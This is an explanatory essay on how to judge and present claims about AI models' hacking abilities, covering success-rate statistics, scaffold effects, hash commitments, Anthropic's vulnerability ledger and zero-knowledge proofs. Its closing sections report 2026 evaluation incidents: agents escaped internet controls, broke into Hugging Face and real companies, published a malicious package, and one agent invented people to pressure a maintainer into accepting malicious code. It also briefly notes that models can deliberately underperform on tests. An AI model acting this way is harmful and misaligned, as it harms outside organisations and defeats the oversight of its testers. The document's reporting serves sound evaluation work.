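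Ten attempts are too few to establish a precise rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It includes every true success rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For three successes in ten, p̂ = 0.3 and n = 10, which gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%.

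| Test | Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Firefox 147 | 181 of 250 | 72% | 67–78% |

The results don't show that the newer checkpoint is twice as good, because the two intervals for the range overlap so much. If both checkpoints were equally capable and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The first checkpoint could not finish it, and the newer one finished it in three of ten attempts.

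The Firefox interval is much narrower because it comes from 250 attempts, but it only covers uncertainty about repeating the same test on the same crashes. Running more attempts on Firefox 147 would not produce an interval for a different target, such as a hospital's network.

Counting only complete attacks also discards information. Opus 4.6 did not finish the range in ten attempts, but even if it were as capable as Mythos Preview, there would be about an 11% chance that Mythos Preview made all three completed attacks. AISI also counted the steps completed, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 while Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the difference.

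The range is easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The designers made sure that a route to the data exists, and a well-run network may not have one. Nobody watches for the attack or tries to stop it, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

A rough calculation with an invented detection rate shows how much the missing defenders might matter. Suppose a real security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attacker would avoid being stopped 0.95^32, or about 19%, of the time. A model that finished 60% of its attacks on the undefended range would finish about 12% against this team. A model might do better by making less noise, but it has no reason to on a range without defenders.

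AISI rightly concluded from its April test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* makes the same general point, that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

### Results from later models

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Its first reported result was two successes in ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI later reported three in ten. With so few attempts, a difference of one success means almost nothing.

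Models that anyone can download were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far through the range as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out the previous November. GLM-5.2 is worrying even if it is weaker than Mythos Preview, because no company can monitor or withdraw it.

The most advanced models have improved considerably since the spring. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The testers planted no flaws, so the model sometimes had to find previously unknown ones, called zero-days. It found several, including one in a widely used database program that let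 it run its own commands on the server.

Irregular also tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them, but its average success rate was 59%. A company could truthfully report "nine out of ten" to impress legislators or a 41% failure rate to reassure them. Epoch AI lists average success rates of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark, and Irregular told Epoch AI that different developers' results are comparable.

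Astra still failed every challenge in Irregular's hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But Irregular's difficulty ratings don't reliably predict which challenges a model can solve. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but only 30% of those rated medium, so beating a "hard" target doesn't prove that a model can beat everything rated easier.

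A demonstration of Mythos Preview is now a poor guide to what the best models can do. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that both models match or exceed Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reports ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra. Penligent adds that the benchmark starts from known flaws.

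### Whether the model or its scaffold did the work

Riegler and colleagues ran a second experiment that gives a reason to be cautious about perfect scores. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws and searched it with a system built around a very small language model, which has 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a consumer laptop.

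The system included a lot of help for the model. One component scanned the code for suspicious patterns. Another ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared by hand, and a standard tool detected the resulting crashes. The researchers then removed the pattern scanner, the prepared inputs and a component that tidied up the labels, and ran the same model on the same program.

| Set-up | Flaws found |
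|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 9 |
| Model without the handcrafted parts, counting crashes it caused | 0 of 9 |
| Model without the handcrafted parts, counting vulnerable lines it cited | 2 of 9 |

The model alone pointed to two of the vulnerable lines and correctly named the type of flaw in only one. It never made the program crash. In the full system, another component had also found the one flaw credited to the model's reading of the code. A presenter who showed only the first result and said "our model found every flaw" would have credited the model with work done by conventional software.

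Riegler and colleagues had revised the system five times against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other programs. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the source code. The researchers did not test a larger model, which might need much less help. But revision cannot explain the gap between finding nine flaws and finding none, since the model stayed the same and only the scaffold changed.

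Larger models depend on their scaffolds too, though perhaps less. Riegler and colleagues cite a study called AgentFlow, in which the same model completed from 20% to 80% of a set of computer tasks, depending on the scaffold. In the ExploitBench results of May 2026, only one model besides Mythos Preview gained full control of V8. It did so for two flaws, and only with a proprietary scaffold.

Anthropic's results are more convincing evidence than the nine-out-of-nine score that success came from the model rather than its scaffold. The scaffold for the OpenBSD search added little beyond ordinary programming tools. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 had the same set-up as Mythos Preview and almost never succeeded, so most of the difference between them must come from the model. ExploitGym runs each model in the scaffold its developer recommends, which makes it harder to separate the model's effect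 from the scaffold's when comparing companies.

AISI's range uses a fairly standard scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, with access to Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking software. Any competent attacker could assemble something similar, so the result is more relevant to real attacks than one that depended on secret tools.

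Running a live demonstration a second time with an older model would make it much clearer how much the new model contributed. The presenter could keep everything else the same and let the audience watch. If the older model also breaks in, the scaffold or an easy target may explain most of the success.

### Human help

"Autonomous" usually means that nobody intervened during the run, though people may have contributed beforehand. In the OpenBSD search, Anthropic's researchers chose the program, wrote the scaffold and decided to look mainly for memory errors, which the team had experience in checking. Mythos Preview then worked without further guidance, and ranked the files itself by how likely they were to contain flaws.

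Help during a run is easy to overlook. A researcher who restarts a stuck model, or tells it that it is "getting warm", may have supplied the hardest part of the attack. Stopping the run after a promising result also helps, because the model might otherwise have gone on to break what it had built. The presenter should record every message a person sends after the start, including those that seem trivial.

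Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. This suggests that a user needs little hacking skill. But the engineers worked at an AI company and could presumably program well, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how many nights produced nothing.

### What the attacker gains

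Even a model that works alone and succeeds every time may add little danger if attackers can already do the same thing. To measure uplift properly, researchers would give two comparable groups of people the same targets and the same amount of time. One group would have the model, and the other would have the best existing tools, including older AI models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices break into a test network 2% of the time without the model and 20% with it, while experts go from 70% to 75%. The model's uplift is 18 percentage points for novices and five for experts. Demonstrations by experts using the model would look more impressive because they would succeed far more often, but most of those successes would have happened without the model.

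None of the tests described above compares groups of people in this way, but they include comparisons between models, which are a partial substitute. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test exploit building, and concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance in building exploits.

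The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. Mythos Preview may explain the rise, but the organisations also had far more money to spend on searching, including Anthropic's free credits. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

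Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. That advantage would still matter a lot in practice, because attackers and defenders both have limited time to check reports.

Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview also came from people testing different versions with the same name. Epoch AI explains that an early version performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while the version that Project Glasswing members received in April was much stronger.

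A fair comparison should use a tool that attackers can easily get. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows this principle. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. Presenters could apply the same test to a demonstration by running a free model on the same target. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so cost is a weak reason to skip the comparison.

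### What a failed run proves

Failure is weak evidence too, especially a single failure. A model with a 60% success rate will fail in 40% of its demonstrations. Ten failures in a row are more informative, but they don't rule out a substantial ability. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6% chance of failing all ten, since 0.75^10 is 0.056.

A model may fail a demonstration because of the conditions rather than a lack of ability. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt. A one-hour limit in a demonstration may likewise cause a capable model to fail.

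Sometimes a model fails because it commits to the wrong approach. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, did better on the Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the model had identified those flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and so neglected others that it could have exploited.

Cooling Tower is another example. When the first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed, AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the simulated network, so the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI was right to be cautious, given how the newer checkpoint performed soon afterward.

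Riegler and colleagues recommend that developers treat their own test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because somebody else may find a better scaffold or spend more money. They also note that models can deliberately underperform on tests. Failed attempts still provide some evidence. In one external test, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, which is some reason to keep installing updates. But it would be reckless to leave a system unprotected because a model once failed to break into it.

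### A claim sheet

A presenter can fit most of what an audience needs on one page. The sheet below covers AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, one of the better documented cases. Public information about the bank demonstration in May would fill little more than the first row, and Warner's claim about classified systems doesn't even include the number of targets.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Mythos Preview can carry out a complete attack on a small, weakly defended company network after someone gives it access |
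| Model version | The first checkpoint AISI tested, not the newer one |
| Target | The Last Ones: 32 steps, about 20 computers, no active defenders or defensive software, no penalty for alarms |
| Attempts | 10, with up to 100 million tokens each |
| Successes | 3 complete attacks (95% interval 11–60%); average of 22 steps |
| Cost | Not published; perhaps $425 per full-length attempt |
| Human help | AISI built the network, provided access and told the model to attack; it reports no help during the runs |
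| Scaffold | A standard agent with Kali Linux and some additional hacking tools |
| Safeguards | AISI does not describe the settings; Anthropic monitored users of the limited release but did not block their requests |
| Comparison model | Claude Opus 4.6: no complete attacks in 10 attempts; average of 16 steps |

The cost is an estimate. AISI put a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, and Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview. An attempt with Mythos Preview would therefore cost about $425 if both models used tokens in a similar way. Ten attempts would cost about $4,250, or about $1,400 for each complete attack. A presenter from AISI could replace the estimate with the actual bill.

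## Proving a discovery without revealing it

Presenters can safely describe a simulated network in full, but with an unpatched flaw in real software, even naming the program tells attackers where to look. Anthropic had this problem with thousands of flaws in April 2026 and published hash commitments, which let outsiders check later that it already had its evidence at the time. Presenters can also use a zero-knowledge proof, bring in an outside reviewer, or demonstrate the same skill on a flaw that everyone has had time to fix.

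### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash, or to find two documents with the same hash.

Suppose a tester has found the flaw in the clinic's login page. She wants to tell a committee about it now but publish the details only after the clinic has fixed it.

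1. She writes a document m that describes the flaw and the form that exploits it.
2. She draws a random number r, 256 bits long, and keeps both r and m secret.
3. She computes c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining r and m end to end, and publishes c.
4. After the fix, she publishes r and m. Anyone can compute H(r ‖ m) and check that it equals c.

The scheme needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means c reveals nothing useful about m. Binding means the tester can't later open c with a different document. Without binding, she could publish c in April, wait for somebody else to find a flaw in May, and claim she had known about it all along.

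The random number protects documents that an attacker could guess. If m were the single sentence "The clinic's login page accepts a form with no password", an attacker could write a program to produce 10 million sentences like it, each naming a different system and mistake. At a million hashes a second, the program would try them all in ten seconds, and a match would reveal the flaw. With r in front of m, the attacker would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. The tester should fix the length of r in advance, because otherwise she could later claim that the first words of m were part of r.

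### Whether Anthropic uses a random value

The April post lists 15 hashes, each of a vulnerability report or an exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe hashing the documents with SHA3-224, a standard hash function, and don't mention adding a random value first. They rely on the difficulty of recovering a document from its hash, but anyone who guessed the exact text could confirm the guess by hashing it. An attacker would have little hope of guessing correctly, because the reports are probably long and the exploits are programs. Adding a random value would have taken almost no effort and removed even that small risk.

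Their explanation of binding is also a little loose. They say revealing a different document is impossible "for similar reasons", but binding depends on a separate property. It must be hard to find any two documents with the same hash, because a dishonest presenter could prepare such a pair before publishing anything. For SHA3-224, finding a pair would take roughly 2^112 attempts, so the commitments are binding in practice.

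On 22 May, Anthropic launched a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a structured file containing the project's name, the flaw's type and location, severity ratings, a description, steps to reproduce the problem, and a separate hash of the exploit or test file. The listed fields do not include a random value.

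The file does contain a finding identifier, which ends in eight characters that look random. If they come from an alphabet of 32, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a machine that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in under 20 minutes. The identifier is therefore a poor substitute for r. The long description and the hash of the test file protect much better, because an attacker would have to guess both exactly. Any entries that Anthropic committed early would be the riskiest, since the file records missing details as blanks.

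### What a commitment proves

An opened commitment proves that the document existed when the presenter published the hash. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or severe, or that the model found it. A person could have written or bought the report. Until the presenter opens the commitment, outsiders can't be sure that a report exists, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files behind their hashes "could be empty".

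A company can change the hashes and dates on its own website, so somebody else should keep a copy of the hashes. In the ledger, the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's internal records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. Alan Coopersmith, who posts from an Oracle address, announced the ledger on a public security mailing list the next day. His post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), quoted the ledger's first total of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities. If he had copied the hashes too, readers wouldn't have to rely on Anthropic for their dates.

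A presenter can also cheat by publishing hashes of 100 guesses, revealing the five that turned out to be right, and staying silent about the rest. The ledger partly prevents this because Anthropic never removes a hash, and marks abandoned entries as withdrawn or duplicate. But if it does so before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash and the date, and can't tell a duplicate from a mistake.

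Correcting a report also breaks the link with the original commitment, because the edited file has a new hash and needs a new entry.

### Whether Anthropic has opened the April commitments

Anthropic promised to replace each of the 15 hashes with a link to the document behind it within "90 plus 45 days" of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. The post doesn't give the reporting dates, but the deadline was 20 August at the latest for any flaw reported by the day of the post, and later for flaws reported afterwards.

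On 17 July, the post still printed all 15 hashes, which did not break the promise because only 101 days had passed. One hash covers a report on a cryptography library flaw that had become public on the morning of the post. Anthropic's policy at the time was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which would have put that report's publication in late May. It is unclear whether Anthropic has, since July, revealed what any of the 15 hashes cover.

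The most interesting of the 15 concerns a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets one physical computer run several simulated ones and keeps them apart. Cloud companies depend on it to separate their customers. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found a way for a malicious customer's machine to write into the host's memory, though the model could not build a working exploit. They did not name the product, and by July they had still not revealed what the hash stood for.

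The product was probably Firecracker, an open source monitor from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's post, describes a Firecracker flaw that could let a customer's machine crash the monitor or possibly run code on the host. The public vulnerability database GCVE credits Anthropic with finding the flaw, and Anthropic's ledger now lists it. These details fit the April description, but neither company has confirmed the match in these documents.

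The ledger entry cannot be used to verify the April commitment, even if both concern the same flaw. The April hash covers a particular exploit or test file, while the ledger hash covers a structured report and uses a different hash function. If Anthropic published the original file, anyone could compute its SHA3-224 hash and compare it with the one from April.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

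The hashes don't show how many of the findings are real. To show that, Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage between the model first flagging a possible vulnerability and its repair. The May column below gives Anthropic's figures from the ledger's launch.

| Stage | What it counts | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws that a Claude model produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
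| Externally reviewed | Candidates that an outside security firm checked by hand | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | Findings sent to maintainers with the firms' check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | Findings sent without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reported | Both types of report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Reports to which a maintainer responded | 1,451 | 3,635 |
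| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is only a suspected flaw, so the candidate count, though the largest number in the table, is the least informative about real flaws. Six outside firms then try to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic says this human work limits the speed of the whole process. Its backlog grew between May and November, with about four new candidates for every additional report.

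The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after the firms' review. Some of the others were duplicates or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Many were vulnerabilities that Anthropic and the firms had lacked the capacity to report.

Maintainers can judge a report better than the firms can, because they know how people use their software. They may also be stricter. For example, curl's developers accepted most of an Anthropic service's reports as bugs but very few as vulnerabilities. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of confirmations, though patches come later. A patch shows that maintainers thought the code worth changing, but not that the flaw was severe or that users have installed the fix.

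About 63% of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers without the firms checking them first. According to the ledger in May, Anthropic sent such reports at the maintainers' request. By November, the ledger listed direct reporting as a normal route that Anthropic "also" used when maintainers asked. Carlini and colleagues had promised to announce any relaxation of human review before making it. The ledger discloses the new practice, but not whether Anthropic announced it in advance. The ledger's introduction calls all 5,087 reports "vulnerabilities", which is too generous because, by the ledger's own account, the direct ones may contain false positives.

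### Why the 94.2% may not hold for the rest

The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, or 94.2%. At that rate, the 31,590 candidates they had not reviewed would include nearly 30,000 more real flaws. If only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, there would be about 15,800 more.

Anthropic gave priority to reviewing the candidates that looked most serious, so the higher estimate is less reliable than it would be with a random sample. Among 1,868 findings for which the ledger compares severity ratings, Claude had rated 77% as high or critical. Less serious candidates could be just as likely to be real, or they could include a larger share of vague suspicions that nobody can reproduce. Flaws like the clinic's, which cause no crash, are also harder to confirm than memory errors.

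"Confirmed" bugs also include some that duplicate known problems and some that the maintainer may not consider worth fixing. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms sometimes make mistakes. The firms are outside reviewers, but Anthropic hired them, so they are not entirely disinterested.

The firms could estimate the confirmation rate for all the unreviewed candidates with little effort by checking a random sample. With a sample of 200, the estimate would probably be within seven percentage points of the true rate.

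A flaw's severity is even less certain than whether it is real. In April, the firms' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of 198 reports, and Carlini and colleagues used that agreement to suggest that there were over a thousand more critical flaws. In November, the overall match was still 88% on the much larger set. But of the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%, and moved most of the rest down to high. Overall agreement was still strong because most findings were in the high category, where the firms and Claude usually agreed. Counts of "critical" flaws presented to legislators should therefore use the firms' ratings.

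Three of the totals fell from October to November because Anthropic found that many reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them. Anthropic explained the correction publicly, which makes the ledger more credible.

### Deadlines and the ledger's first critic

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to hurry and gives the audience a date after which the presenter should be able to support the claim.

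Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined the ledger nearly three weeks after its launch. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he reported that ten findings had already passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. The ledger had shown the same 27 fixed findings since its first day. It even omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in detail in April.

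Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw and many others to the ledger. By 2 November, the ledger listed just under 100 of the 230 entries that Anthropic's findings had received in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The others were still inside their disclosure windows or awaiting publication by the catalogue. On that date, every report that Anthropic had sent by 22 May was more than 135 days old. The entries missing from the ledger don't prove that Anthropic is late, because a finding can become public without a CVE entry and maintainers can get extensions. A running count of overdue findings would make it much easier to check whether Anthropic is late.

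Garrity also found patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report, perhaps because the maintainer had found the flaw independently or another researcher had reported it first. For one flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the security company Aisle had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. A commitment would not reveal an earlier discovery like this, because two people can both honestly hold a report of the same flaw.

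Garrity thought the policy contradicted itself because Anthropic promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but also promised to wait 45 days after a patch. The policy most likely means that Anthropic first reveals that the flaw exists and later publishes the full technical details. Garrity is right that the exceptions make it hard to predict when Anthropic will reveal the details behind a particular hash.

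The deadlines will soon be shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these terms for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

| Situation | Earlier policy | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Lower severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Usual wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

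A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target falls to seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

This means the audience of a demonstration could check a serious claim after about two months instead of four and a half. But a small team of volunteers has a third of the time to fix a serious flaw before its existence becomes public. Anthropic can adjust the deadline for unusually difficult repairs, and may need to do so often.

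### Zero-knowledge proofs of vulnerability

With a hash commitment, the audience can't check the discovery until the presenter reveals it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the presenter can convince them immediately that an input breaks a program, without revealing the input. Strictly, the proof shows that the presenter knows such an input, not just that one exists.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) opens with a security analyst's dilemma. If the analyst publishes a flaw, attackers can use it against the public, but if the analyst tells only the vendor, the vendor can ignore it and leave its customers in danger. A proof would show customers that the danger is real without revealing the exploit.

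The method has two inputs, a public program and a secret exploit. It works roughly as follows:

1. The presenter and the audience agree on the exact version of the program and on what counts as breaking it, such as writing outside the memory it has reserved.
2. A compiler turns this into a very large system of equations, which has a solution only if some input breaks the program in the agreed way.
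3. The presenter runs the program on the secret exploit and records what the computer does at each step. The record supplies the solution.
4. The presenter produces a proof of knowing a solution, and the audience checks it.

A simple version of the last step uses commitments. The presenter scrambles the record, commits to every piece, and lets the audience choose at random which pieces to open. Because of the scrambling, the opened pieces reveal nothing by themselves. Someone without an exploit can't prepare good answers to every possible choice. If a cheating presenter has a 50% chance of passing each round, the chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Practical systems use more efficient mathematics but still rely heavily on random checks.

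The work needed for a proof depends heavily on how many steps the program takes, because the equations have to cover all of them. *Cheesecloth* includes proofs for flaws in the image converter GRIT, in FFmpeg, and in OpenSSL. The OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers. The compiler reduced the Heartbleed run from 25 million steps to 1.3 million. An attack that chains several flaws through a browser and an operating system could be much longer than this single run of one program.

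*Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works on compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. It needs no source code and isn't limited to a few types of flaw. The proofs are non-interactive, so the presenter produces a file that anyone can check later on their own. The project began with US military research funding. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) described the aim as letting companies and researchers communicate without fear of sabotage or scorn.

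Green and colleagues built their proofs for the MSP430, a family of small processors used in embedded devices. This is promising for a presenter who wants to warn about a water pump's controller, but much less helpful for a claim about a modern browser, which runs on far more complicated processors.

The statement of the proof can itself reveal dangerous information. It names the program and the type of failure, and the simplifications that make the proof practical to compute may reveal which parts of the code the exploit uses. A hash computed with a random value hides even the program's name.

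Flaws in a program's logic are also harder to state. For the clinic's login page, the presenter and the audience would first have to define "logging in without permission" precisely enough for a compiler to use. Even a valid proof establishes nothing about the AI model, because the presenter might have learned the input from a human researcher or needed 1,000 attempts to find it.

### Outside reviewers and patched flaws

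An outside reviewer with access to the flaw, the target software and the model's logs can judge whether the exploit works under normal settings, how much damage it could do, and whether a person helped. Neither cryptographic method can show these things. But the audience has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and one more organisation holds the dangerous details.

Outsiders have to take less on trust when a flaw has been patched, because the presenter can publish everything. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux memory flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for each one, tried to write an attack that would give an ordinary user full control of the computer. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The team published detailed accounts of two of these attacks, both using flaws patched more than a year earlier.

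This was a fairly safe way to show a dangerous skill. The two attacks also needed a permission that well-protected machines usually disable. But the team chose the two examples because they were impressive, and gave the model the flaws instead of having it find them. The model may also have remembered some of the answers. In a few cases the team noticed it referring to published instructions, though they thought its work on new flaws was similarly sophisticated.

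| Method | What the audience can establish | What an attacker could learn | What the audience must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The document existed by a certain date, once the presenter opens it | Almost nothing before the opening, if the presenter used a random value | Everything about the contents until then |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The presenter knows an input that breaks a particular program | The program, the type of failure and perhaps the code involved | How the presenter found the input, and how much harm it could do |
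| Outside reviewer | A qualified outsider thinks the flaw is real and severe, and that the model found it | Nothing unless the reviewer leaks | The reviewer's skill and independence |
| Patched flaw | The model can exploit a known flaw of this type | A method that still works on machines without the update | Any claim about new flaws |

For a session with legislators in 2026, a zero-knowledge proof would rarely be worth the effort. A live run on a patched flaw shows them the model's skill, and a reviewer can vouch for the unpatched findings. Commitments make that review harder to manipulate. Before it starts, the presenter publishes a hash of the document for each claimed finding. The reviewer then picks 30 findings at random and asks to see their documents. If at least 10% of the claims were false, the chance of drawing 30 good ones would be at most about 4% (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042). The hashes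 prevent the presenter from swapping a weak finding for a stronger one after the draw, and only the reviewer sees the 30 flaws.

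## Running the demonstration without harming anyone

A demonstration on a patched flaw can still hurt somebody, because the model may attack something other than the target. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this several times during evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Testers may run a task hundreds of times with safeguards off, often with nobody watching live. A presenter needs only a few runs on one target, and staff can watch every one, so harm should be easier to prevent. But presenters also tell a model with lowered safeguards to break in, and they too can be wrong about what it can reach.

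### The test incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents, copies of the models working with tools over many steps, looked for the answers instead. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

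OpenAI had missed several warnings. An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI patched what it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

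Fortune (2026) reported that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings is therefore OpenAI's own, though it is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the testing company Irregular had supplied the environments and that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

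In four of the six runs, a model attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and accessed several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

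Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate offers a presenter little reassurance, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even those in which it never did.

CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) adds Google and Meta to the companies whose models carried out hacks, but it only names them, so a presenter can't learn from it which precaution failed. According to the article, Anthropic's models also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which conflicts with OpenAI's account attributing the attack to two OpenAI models.

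### How often a model leaves its task

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted on systems or people in ways their tasks did not authorise. It counts 19 of these out-of-scope actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

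Agents acted out of scope in ten of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so the agent believed it had no legitimate way to finish. These setup errors can't be the whole explanation, since some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed.

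In September, AISI published a second test, in which the outsiders were simulated too. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on.

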